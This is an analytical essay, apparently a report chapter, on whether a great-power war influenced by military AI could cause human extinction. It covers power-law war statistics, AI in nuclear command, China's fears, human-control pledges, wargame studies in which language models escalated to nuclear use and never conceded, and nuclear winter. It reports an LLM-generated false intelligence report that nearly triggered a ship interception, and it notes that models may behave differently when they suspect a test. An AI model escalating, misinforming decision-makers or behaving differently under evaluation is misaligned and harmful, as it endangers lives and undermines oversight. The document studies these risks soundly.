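Both possibilities deserve some weight. Suppose, for illustration, that before considering the peace since 1953 someone thinks it 65% likely that the risk stayed at 2% a year and 35% likely that it fell to 0.4%. Seventy-three years of peace should change these odds to about 36% and 64%. The chance of a great-power war next year is then about 1%, and the chance of at least one by 2100 is about 45%. Starting at 80% for an unchanged risk raises the chance by 2100 to 54%, and starting at 40% lowers it to 34%. These changes in the starting odds move the result by only about 10 percentage points either way, but the fall to 0.4% is also a guess, so the range of reasonable answers is wider.

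None of these wars involved AI, so they are a starting point for estimating the risk of war, but we can't use them to measure how much AI adds. If AI raised the yearly chance of war from 1% to 1.5%, the effect would be large over a century, but nobody could detect it in the record of wars for many decades.

### The heavy tail of war deaths

Most wars are small, and a few are enormous. In Clauset's data they range from 1,000 battle deaths, the minimum for inclusion, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed in the first half of the twentieth century that the number of wars falls in a regular way as their size increases. The pattern is close to a power law:

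P(a war causes at least x deaths) = (x / m)^(−k)

Here m is the size at which the pattern begins, and k controls how quickly large wars become rare. If k is 0.5, a war at least four times as deadly is half as likely, and a war at least a hundred times as deadly is a tenth as likely. Human height is distributed very differently, since nobody is even twice as tall as the average. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* concludes that catastrophic and ordinary wars are the same kind of event, at least statistically, because a single formula covers both.

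Killing 8 billion people in battle would take a war about 480 times as deadly as the Second World War. If k is 0.5, a war at least that deadly is only about 22 times less likely than one at least as deadly as the Second World War. Published estimates of k run from about 0.35 to 0.74, which makes the larger war between about 9 and 97 times less likely. A modest difference in the slope fitted to observed wars therefore changes the estimated probability of extinction about tenfold.

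Braumoeller fitted a power law to wars of all sizes and used it to estimate that a given war has about a 1% chance of reaching 10 million battle deaths, about a 0.5% chance of reaching 30 million, and at least a 0.03% chance of reaching 8 billion. With one war starting every two years or so, that last per-war probability works out to about 0.015% a year, or a little over 1% by 2100.

The figure could be too low, because it covers only deaths in battle. The Second World War killed about 17 million people in battle and more than 70 million in total. If a future war had the same ratio, about 2 billion battle deaths would mean that everyone died. Using that lower threshold with k at 0.5 would double the estimate.

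But there are much better reasons to think that the estimate is too high. The calculation treats every war as having the same potential to grow, though a border clash between Guatemala and Belize is far less likely to lead to human extinction than a clash between China and the United States. It also assumes that a war which has killed most of humanity can keep growing as easily as a small one. Armies would struggle to keep fighting without food, fuel and commanders, and to cause extinction the war would also have to kill people who have no part in it, such as farmers in Australia.

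The power-law formula must fail at some point, because it makes a war with 800 million deaths as likely to reach 8 billion as a war with 8 billion deaths is to reach 80 billion, which is more people than exist. Cioffi-Revilla and Midlarsky (2004) think the largest wars are already rarer than a power law implies. They suggest that the public presses harder for peace as more of the population is drawn in, and that a big enough war becomes too complicated to run. Neither explanation is fully convincing, especially for a nuclear exchange that could be over in hours.

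### How much lower should the estimate be?

Other curves can fit the same wars and yield very different estimates of extinction risk. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009) compared a power law with four alternatives and found no good reason to prefer the power law.

Small wars may be a poor guide to large ones, so the risk can also be estimated from only the deadliest tenth of years, measured by combat deaths as a share of world population. A power law fitted to those years gives an extinction risk of about 0.012% a year, close to the 0.015% from all wars. A generalised Pareto distribution gives exactly zero. This more flexible curve includes the power law as a special case but can also have a maximum, and here the maximum falls short of killing everyone. Both curves fit the observed years almost equally well, with the power law explaining 99.7% of the variation and the generalised Pareto distribution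 99.8%.

So the big reduction in the estimate comes from allowing the curve to bend, and dropping the smaller wars does not lower it by itself. Fitting 111 types of curve to the deadliest years and taking the median result gives a yearly extinction risk of about 6 in 100 trillion, or once in 16 trillion years.

The median is a questionable choice here. Suppose that 33 curves give a risk of practically zero and one gives 0.022% a year. The median is then practically zero, while the mean is about 0.0006% a year, or 1 in 155,000. It is a fair objection to the mean that one badly chosen curve can raise the estimate a hundred-million-fold. But the median can ignore a curve that has a 10% chance of being right, and a 10% chance that the risk is substantial matters a great deal when estimating the probability of extinction. It would be better to weight each curve by how plausible it is, though the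 data are little help in choosing the weights.

Researchers also disagree about whether to count deaths per war or per year. Counting per year makes sense for extinction, because a war that killed 8 billion people over a century would leave survivors if people kept having children. The world's population grew by about 2% during the First World War and 5% during the Second. But one terrible year of war often follows another, so treating each year as independent understates how bad a large war can get once it has begun.

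The trillion-year figure looks like an overcorrection. Someone who believed it would need evidence strong enough to multiply the odds about 16 million times before accepting a risk of one in a million a year. It is hard to believe we should be that certain war won't cause human extinction when the world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, several tense rivalries between states that own them, and laboratories that could make new pathogens. Using the figure only as a starting point, to be adjusted for modern weapons, avoids that objection, but then nearly all of the final estimate comes from the adjustment and very little from the history of war.

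Weapons have changed so much that older wars are a poor guide to how destructive a war could be now. About a third of the wars in the Correlates of War data began before 1900, when no army could have killed all of humanity however long it fought. The historian Ian Morris guesses that the military capacity of Western countries grew 50-fold between 1900 and 2000. Destructive power hasn't only increased, though, since the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike is much smaller than at its peak in 1962.

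Extrapolating from past wars gives only weak evidence for or against a war that causes extinction. No observed war comes close to that size, so the data can't show whether the curve continues, bends or stops before reaching it. Even less extreme forecasts have this problem. Clauset's model gives a 50% chance of a war with a billion battle deaths within the next 1,339 years, and Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* notes that the forecast assumes no fundamental change in how large wars arise. A billion deaths would be 60 times the battle deaths of the Second World War, but would still leave most of humanity alive. Studying the weapons, the effects on food and climate, and the survivors is more useful than fitting another curve for finding out whether a war could kill everyone else.

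### What armed forces use AI for

According to Yuan (2026), militaries already use AI to detect threats, support commanders' decisions, and choose and attack targets in fast-moving combat. The paper also reports that nuclear-armed states are integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the networks that carry warnings to leaders and their orders to the forces.

In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), its director Daryl Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to use AI in both conventional and nuclear systems. They want to process more information faster, which the Pentagon calls a "decision advantage". US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, has said it wants AI to improve decision-making, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. Statements like these describe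 aims, but not which systems are in service, how well they work or how much officers rely on them.

No state is known to have given AI the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, says that nobody is doing so, but that AI will now shape everything leaders use to decide whether to fire, as reported in La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The second point is probably more important, because a president who makes the final decision in person still relies on a warning, an assessment of the enemy's plans and a list of options, and AI could have influenced all of them.

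Military use of AI can go wrong even when no nuclear weapons are involved. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to produce an intelligence report. The report indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. CNN revealed the episode in September. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats it as an event that could have led to human extinction.

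Boarding a ship would have been a serious provocation, but a war would have required China to respond with force and both governments to keep escalating. Even then, extinction would have been a remote outcome. The incident does show that a false report can get a long way through a military organisation even when people are in charge at every stage. Human supervision only helps if the supervisor has a reason to doubt the report and enough time to check it.

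Kimball worries about these conditions. People under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement (automation bias), and AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong. Commanders in a hurry may choose from a list of responses generated by software and never consider one that isn't on it, such as a private call to the other side. He also warns that autonomous weapons could attack sites connected with an enemy's nuclear forces and provoke nuclear retaliation, even if nobody had meant to start a nuclear war.

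The public record probably overrepresents failures. A system that recognises a false alarm and prevents a crisis is unlikely to make the news, and the armed forces that own it would rarely want to explain how it works. We can't judge from one alarming case whether AI has made military intelligence more or less reliable overall.

Militaries also adopt AI much more slowly than companies develop it. Perry World House argues that AI's effect on war depends on how well organisations fit it into their training, doctrine and routines, and that this takes years. A new model won't be running a nuclear warning system a month after its release. The delay gives governments time to agree on limits, but it doesn't protect them from an analyst who uses a chatbot badly.

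### China's fears for its second strike

Chris Buckley, the New York Times's chief China correspondent, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies by civilian and military researchers for a report published on 23 November 2026. In many of the studies, the researchers worry that American AI could find, track and destroy China's nuclear missiles before China could use them. If it could, China would lose some of its second-strike capability.

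Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, quotes two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". La Nouvelle Tribune and *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*, from the French technology site Clubic, give the same figures. All three are repeating the New York Times, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The figures are the two researchers' projection about another country's future system. Lautier, in *IA et nucléaire*, stresses that this is a scenario and that nobody has demonstrated such an American capability.

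The effect of this speed also depends on how it is used. During an incoming attack, AI that gathered and checked information in 90 seconds could give the president more time to think, because the missiles would take just as long to arrive. But if the same speed let the United States find and strike mobile launchers before they moved, China would have less time to react. The researchers worry mainly about an American attack, and China would find it hard to tell which purpose a faster system was meant to serve.

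China's smaller arsenal helps explain the worry. Clubic reports estimates that China has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. The United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed and thousands more in their stockpiles. If an American first strike destroyed 95% of China's warheads, about 31 would survive. That might still deter any sane president, but a Chinese planner could reasonably want a bigger margin, particularly if missile defences might stop some of the remaining warheads.

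China has been adding to that margin for years, and has built about 320 new missile silos in its northern deserts. On 6 July 2026 it fired what is believed to be a JL-2 missile from a submarine into the Pacific, more than 7,200 kilometres away. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) describes this as the first test of the missile's full range. From waters near China, a JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the mainland United States. The Pentagon thinks China's submarines already carry a longer-range replacement.

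This build-up began about a decade ago, so fear of AI can't fully explain it, but that fear predates the New York Times report. In 2025 the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, described Chinese experts as broadly concerned that American AI threatened their country's ability to retaliate. It cited a Chinese study from that March predicting that China would respond by making its nuclear forces more mobile and better at getting through defences. China's Rocket Force, which controls most of the country's nuclear missiles, is now studying how AI could help them get through defences. American planners could see those improvements as a new threat and respond.

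The studies are good evidence of what worries Chinese researchers, but much weaker evidence of what American AI can do. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the investigation doesn't show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, least of all mobile or hidden ones, and that it contains no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers in any country may also have reasons to emphasise threats. But even a mistaken fear could push Beijing towards war.

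Some of the Chinese research is about dangers on China's own side. Two military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false data and disrupt decisions throughout the chain of command, and other researchers fear that commanders will trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. Kimball has similar concerns about the American military. Experts in both countries therefore have a common problem to discuss, even if neither government wants to reveal how its systems work.

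### Promises to keep humans in control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should remain in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the White House account, they also called for military AI to be developed with care. The statement was the two governments' clearest joint commitment on the subject up to that point. The governments held no official talks afterward on how to put it into practice. The statement also didn't define human control, so the term could cover both a general who has an hour to question a warning and one who has 30 seconds to press "confirm".

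In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution is a recommendation, so it doesn't legally oblige any nuclear state to change its systems. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch nuclear weapons by itself, but have not formally committed to renouncing it.

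Older limits on nuclear weapons have weakened. New START, the last treaty restricting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House says the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's growing arsenal obstructed efforts to extend it. In May 2026, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended their review conference without agreeing on a final document, even after the chair had cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles. These failures leave governments with fewer reliable facts about each other's forces just as AI is giving them new reasons for suspicion.

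In November 2026, leaders met in Shenzhen, China, for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to Actualno, they didn't mention AI's role in nuclear weapons. The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI.

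By Bessent's account, the promise of human involvement would cover more decisions than it did in Lima, where it applied only to the use of nuclear weapons. It might have covered the decision to intercept the Chinese ship that spring, for instance. But his account is one government's description of what two leaders agreed, and "involved" is a very weak requirement that the ship incident would have met, since people were involved from beginning to end.

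Kimball wants the main nuclear states to commit formally, ideally in a binding agreement, to effective human control rather than just a person's presence. He also wants them to hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation. Finally, he wants them to move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation, which would give leaders time to find out whether a warning was true. That last change would help even if the rivals never learned how to inspect each other's software. But China would find it difficult to accept if its generals believed that missiles they didn't launch quickly would be destroyed on the ground.

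## Crisis simulations and survey experiments with AI

Keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons helps less if AI makes that human more likely to use them. Researchers have looked for evidence of this by having language models run imaginary countries and by asking people what they would do in imaginary wars. Erskine and Miller (2026) point out that AI could enter the decision to go to war either by responding automatically or by advising the people who decide.

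The experiments are relevant to the probability that a war starts and the probability that it becomes a global catastrophe, which are the first two factors in the chain from war to extinction. None of them measures the probability that such a catastrophe kills everyone. In the wargames, an all-out nuclear attack is only the most escalatory move available, and nobody estimates how many people would survive it.

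### Three language models as nuclear powers

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study in which language models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

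The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 and a much larger army. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move and announced an intended action. They then chose an action without seeing the rival's choice, and it didn't have to match the announcement.

The models chose their actions from an escalation ladder, an idea the American strategist Herman Kahn used to describe how a crisis can worsen step by step. Payne's ladder had 30 rungs. Eight were concessions, one returned all forces to their positions before the crisis, eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military moves, and ten were nuclear. The nuclear rungs ranged from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the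 rungs from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A nuclear move had a 5% to 15% chance of landing one to three rungs higher than the model had chosen, and the rival had no way to know that this was an accident.

Press reports of the study often cite a figure of 95% but disagree on what it measures. The paper gives this figure for two different results. In 95% of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as moving nuclear weapons forward. At least one side crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in or near a battle, also in 95% of games. There were 21 games, so each figure must mean 20. The one game in which neither side crossed the tactical threshold was one that GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

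The figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. It appears to count every move from rung 450 upwards, and two of the higher rungs are threats against the enemy's homeland, not attacks. Claude explained one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne notes that three times a state made such a threat when nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and nobody used a nuclear weapon later in any of them, the figure falls to 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

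The models reached the top rung, all-out nuclear war, only three times, so on either count the 95% figure is not the share of games that ended there. Gemini chose all-out war once, and accidents pushed GPT-5.2 into it twice from lower rungs. Claude escalated to strategic nuclear threats in 64% of its games but never launched an all-out attack.

No model ever made a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, about 7% of all choices. Rivals de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

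GPT-5.2 changed the most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline, it crossed the threshold for nuclear use 1 time out of 6 (counting both sides when it played itself). With a deadline, it did so 8 times out of 8. If deadlines made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. Its win rate also rose from 0% to 75%, but this is weaker evidence because it rests on 4 games without deadlines and 8 with them. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about 6% of the time.

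In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and often did less than it had announced. On the 19th turn, its rival Gemini predicted an all-out conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out nuclear war. A military that tested a model only in calm or open-ended scenarios could similarly underestimate how far it would escalate. But Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, because the deadline scenarios also included an expected nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government.

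### Game rules that reward escalation

These rates of nuclear use are far higher than in real crises, and the game's rules probably explain much of the difference. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A big enough lead in territory won the game. The models didn't see the numbers behind this rule, but after each turn they saw who had gained ground.

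The game didn't penalize the winner for civilian deaths. If both sides launched all-out nuclear attacks on the same turn, the game ended in mutual destruction, but a side that launched alone could win. A win ended the game before the loser could retaliate, so a model that could win with one attack faced little risk of a second strike.

The prompts also discouraged concessions. In one scenario, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive and the side that hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they read that any sign of weakness would drive allies to the rival. Payne finds the complete absence of concessions puzzling and somewhat alarming, but these instructions make it less puzzling. Human players who read them might not have conceded much either.

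Some of the results are partly circular for the same reason. Payne reports that the reasoning behind preventive war appeared in every game about a rising and a declining power. But Claude's explanation for an attack by the rising power cited the scenario's statement that the opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 described a rival leader as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. Payne presents this as a perceptive reading of an opponent, but GPT-5.2's briefing contained almost exactly the same description.

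Payne answers part of this criticism well by pointing out that the same rules and prompts led to very different games. In the scenario about alliances, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to a strategic nuclear threat and ended in 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going past nuclear signalling. The rules can't explain that difference, so the study is fairly good evidence that a government's choice of model would matter. It is much weaker evidence for any particular rate of nuclear use. It is also not obvious that the escalation was misalignment, since the models were often doing what the prompts encouraged.

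### Earlier games and human experts

Language models had already played simpler games of this kind. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models in simulations of eight countries, with every country in a simulation run by the same model. All five models escalated in some form, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

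To know whether this is worse than what people would do, we need people to play the same game. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with more than 100 national-security experts in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, and the models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. The disagreements on the rest varied by model.

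Small changes in the set-up also mattered. The number of actions and their aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked a model to write out a discussion among a team's members or simply to state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction between the players, and telling a model about the players' backgrounds and preferences didn't produce the differences that these produce among people. That last failure would be a particular concern for a general using a model to rehearse how Beijing might respond.

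Agreement on half the actions is hard to interpret by itself, because two teams of experts would also disagree on some of them. A model that agreed with one expert team as often as a second expert team did would be doing well.

Later reports are mixed. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes games in which Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, had five off-the-shelf models act as strategic decision-makers and saw a disturbing pattern. These games are limited as independent evidence because Schneider co-wrote both of the 2024 studies and began the games in the same year.

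*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) found that two simple interventions, neither requiring technical work on the models, substantially reduced escalation in a wargame from an earlier study. If that result holds up, a military could prevent some escalation by giving the models better instructions. A careless or aggressive user could presumably make escalation worse.

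In 2025, Payne and a colleague tested models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it badly hurt their own results, and Claude was more flexible. The newer models in the nuclear games behaved broadly like their predecessors, so some of these differences seem to persist across model generations.

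The models of 2026 still escalate, so greater general ability hasn't removed the problem. These studies can't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk since 2024, because the countries, the rules and the available actions changed along with the models.

### Threats that nobody can call off

In all of these games, a model chooses each move. A government could instead program a computer in advance to launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system of this kind, known as Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate if its leaders were dead. If the system detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

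Dead Hand was meant for defence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, asked whether an aggressor could use a fully automatic system to make its enemies back down. The logic comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Nuclear threats against a nuclear power are normally hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. Automation could make them more believable, because the risk of retaliation wouldn't stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to take that risk into account.

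Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 sitting British members of Parliament (MPs) and more than 1,000 members of the public. All respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervened. Some read that a computer would carry out the threat automatically if Russian sensors detected an intervention, while others read that humans would control the launch as usual.

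*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that the automated threat made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry it out, and made MPs nine points more likely to support backing down. But MPs did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, which fits poorly with the theory that people back down because they believe the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure what a computer would do, and that this was enough to make some of them cautious.

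Chance is another possible explanation. If 50 MPs had read each version and answered yes or no, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be almost 20 points either way. A more detailed scale of answers would narrow the margin, but a nine-point gap in a sample this small is not strong evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects modest and the results somewhat inconsistent.

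Automated threats can also backfire. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, found that automated threats made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than vague threats did. Members of the public, but not MPs, also thought automated threats were more likely than ordinary ones to end in accidental nuclear use.

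Even if automation makes threats more effective, it doesn't necessarily make a great-power war more likely, because NATO doesn't fight Russia over Estonia if it backs down. Suppose, for illustration, that NATO has a 50% chance of intervening against an ordinary threat and a 41% chance against an automated one, and that intervening against an ordinary threat has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. The overall chance of nuclear war with an ordinary threat is then 5%. Automation would reduce it only if the chance of nuclear war after an intervention stayed below about 12%. A system designed to launch when NATO intervened would presumably push that chance much higher. At 50%, the overall chance would be more than 20%, not counting the danger that a false alarm could set off the system when NATO had done nothing.

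A government might try to avoid these dangers by claiming to have an automatic system without building one. Rivals would find this claim very hard to check, since no state would show them the source code. For the same reason, a state that really had handed the decision to a computer might fail to convince its rivals, who would then do what the threat was meant to deter.

### Numbness to mass death

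AI could also influence decisions that humans make themselves. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's systems could help cause such a war without launching a weapon or recommending a strike. Leaders already struggle to grasp what such a war would mean, and AI would add warnings, images and reports faster than anyone could absorb them.

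Slovic and Lin's main evidence about human judgement comes from a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war against Iran that the United States could win, but that a nuclear strike on a major city would end sooner, with no further deaths among American troops. Of those told that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% of those told it would kill 2 million. Twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only four percentage points. Slovic and Lin call this psychic numbing, meaning that people's feelings don't keep up as the number of victims grows.

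The researchers then showed participants both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, so people could respond to the difference when they had a comparison. But total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%, apparently because the smaller strike looked more acceptable next to the larger one.

This is good evidence that the list of options affects how many people support nuclear use. It isn't direct evidence about AI, which had no role in the experiment as Slovic and Lin describe it, and the respondents were members of the public, without a president's advisers or responsibilities. Still, software that draws up options for commanders could make a smaller strike more tempting by listing it beside an extreme one. Slovic and Lin are right that more accurate information would not fix this.

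AI might also reduce the numbing. A program could show the consequences of each option side by side, which turned most supporters away from the larger strike, and it could add a ceasefire to the list. A similar experiment could test whether that would also lower support for the smaller strike.

### From a game to a real crisis

Human players also behave differently in a wargame because nobody dies. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames from 2023 in which Schneider and two colleagues gave some groups of human players a way to hack the enemy's nuclear command systems. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. No state has used nuclear weapons in a real crisis between great powers since 1945. Some of the nuclear use in Payne's study therefore probably comes from playing a game and would have occurred with human players too. The human figures are still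 far below the 95% in Payne's study, but the two games differ too much to tell how much of the gap is due to AI.

A language model might also recognise that it is in a game. Payne's prompts included clues such as a territory score, a limit on the number of turns and, in one scenario, a "critical rule" in capital letters about who would win. A model that noticed them might play to win, or it might take the game for a safety test and behave more cautiously than it would in real use. Since the effect could go either way, the rate of nuclear use in a game is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the same model would recommend it in a real crisis.

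The biggest difference is that humans would normally make the final decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI won't start a nuclear war soon, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. But AI advice could still matter a great deal if leaders followed it even occasionally.

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader would escalate in 10% of crises without AI, and that an AI adviser recommends escalation in 95% of them. If the leader follows the adviser's recommendation in one crisis out of five and otherwise decides as before, the chance of escalation rises to 27%. If the leader follows it in only one crisis out of 50, the chance rises to about 12%.

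Leaders would presumably resist advice to use nuclear weapons more than advice to board a ship or move troops. AI may have the most influence on these smaller steps, as in the incident with the Chinese ship that Biddle described, and they can lead to a crisis in which leaders consider using nuclear weapons. To measure that influence, researchers would need to put experienced officials through the same simulated crisis with and without AI advice and compare how often they escalate.

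## Whether a great-power war could kill everyone

Most of the deaths in an all-out nuclear war would probably come after the attack. In a 2019 study of a possible nuclear war between the United States and Russia, Luisa Rodriguez expected the explosions to kill between 30 million and 75 million people. The famine that followed could kill billions. Even that might not cause extinction, which would depend on what happened to the survivors.

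### How burning cities could cause a famine

A nuclear winter is a long period of cold and darkness in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight around the world. The US National Academies' review *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) covers the process from the explosions to the effects on society.

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave breaks up buildings and starts more fires, though it can also put out flames. If a city contains enough fuel and the weather is right, separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a strong column of hot air above it.

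How long the smoke lasts depends on how high it rises. Smoke in the lower atmosphere disappears within days or weeks, partly because rain washes it out. Smoke that reaches the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, can stay there for years. Soot is dark, so it absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift it higher.

The land would cool quickly and the oceans more slowly, and the cooling might outlast the smoke by decades. Rainfall patterns would change within about two weeks. Damage to the ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach plants and people. Crops would fail from cold, drought and lack of light, too suddenly for farmers to adapt as they might to gradual warming. How many people starved would also depend on whether governments shared or hoarded food.

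Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and her colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 5 billion people would die of hunger after a full-scale war between the United States and Russia (*Nuclear war would cause a global famine and kill billions, study finds*, 2022). Common Dreams (2022) reports that the world's calorie production from food would fall by 90% around four years after the war. These results assume an enormous amount of soot. SOFREP, a military news site, quotes the team as saying that such a war could produce more than 150 million tonnes.

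ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that a rival team led by Jon Reisner predicts milder effects, because the fires would produce much less soot and it would spread less widely.

The severity of a nuclear winter depends as much on the choice of targets as on the physics, because cities contain far more fuel than the farmland and grassland around most missile silos. *The likelihood and severity of a US-Russia nuclear exchange* (Aldred, 2022) summarises a talk in which Rodriguez said that 50 to 100 nuclear explosions over cities would be enough for a severe nuclear winter. Aldred's own modelling gave about 200, though Rodriguez may have meant something different by "severe".

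If AI helped a country find its enemy's missile launchers, a first strike would become more tempting, but the strike would mostly hit remote places and produce little soot. AI could therefore raise the chance of war while lowering the chance that a war causes a global catastrophe. The second effect would disappear if the attacked country fired its surviving missiles at cities.

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided on the question, and a National Academies committee didn't settle it. The committee did no modelling of its own, and its remit excluded radioactive fallout. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but didn't estimate their effects. It also criticised earlier research for assuming far larger arsenals than exist today, or that countries would use every weapon they had, when about half is more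 likely.

The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how people would respond. Old city fires may be poor guides because building materials have changed, and nobody knows how well rubble burns. The uncertainties about smoke also multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that estimates of the fuel in a city, the share that burns, the soot from each tonne burned and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere were all too high by a factor of two. A forecast of 150 teragrams of soot in the stratosphere should then have been about 9.

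The committee wants research groups to run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. At the launch, it asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Xia's 5 billion is a reasonable estimate of how many deaths 150 teragrams of soot might cause, but a war might produce much less soot.

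### Why billions of deaths would leave survivors

If 5 billion people starved, about 3 billion would still be alive. Rodriguez estimated that famine after a US-Russia war would kill between 36% and 96% of the world's population, and even the top of that range would leave more than 300 million people alive.

Some survivors would be in good places to recover. Aldred defines a severe nuclear winter as one that starves almost everyone outside Australasia if people make little effort to change how they produce food. Australia and New Zealand have more than 30 million people between them, and Vermeer, the RAND scientist, thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

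People could also adapt by planting hardier crops, farming edible algae or expanding farming in the tropics. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks at how New Zealand could feed itself if it lost all trade, including with Australia. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether people could eat a balanced diet after a war that produced 150 teragrams of soot. It warns that nobody knows how much industry, energy supply and trade would still work, and that governments might make matters worse.

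ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that humans would go extinct only if any survivors were also unable to support themselves or have children. Burning more cities may not be enough to cause this. Once smoke is thick enough, adding more may block little extra sunlight, according to the National Academies.

The survivors might still die out later. RAND researchers warned in a 2025 study of AI and extinction that a small population in a collapsed society could be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. As some evidence against this, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate, based on the long survival of the genus *Homo*, that the risk of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years would be less than 1.2%.

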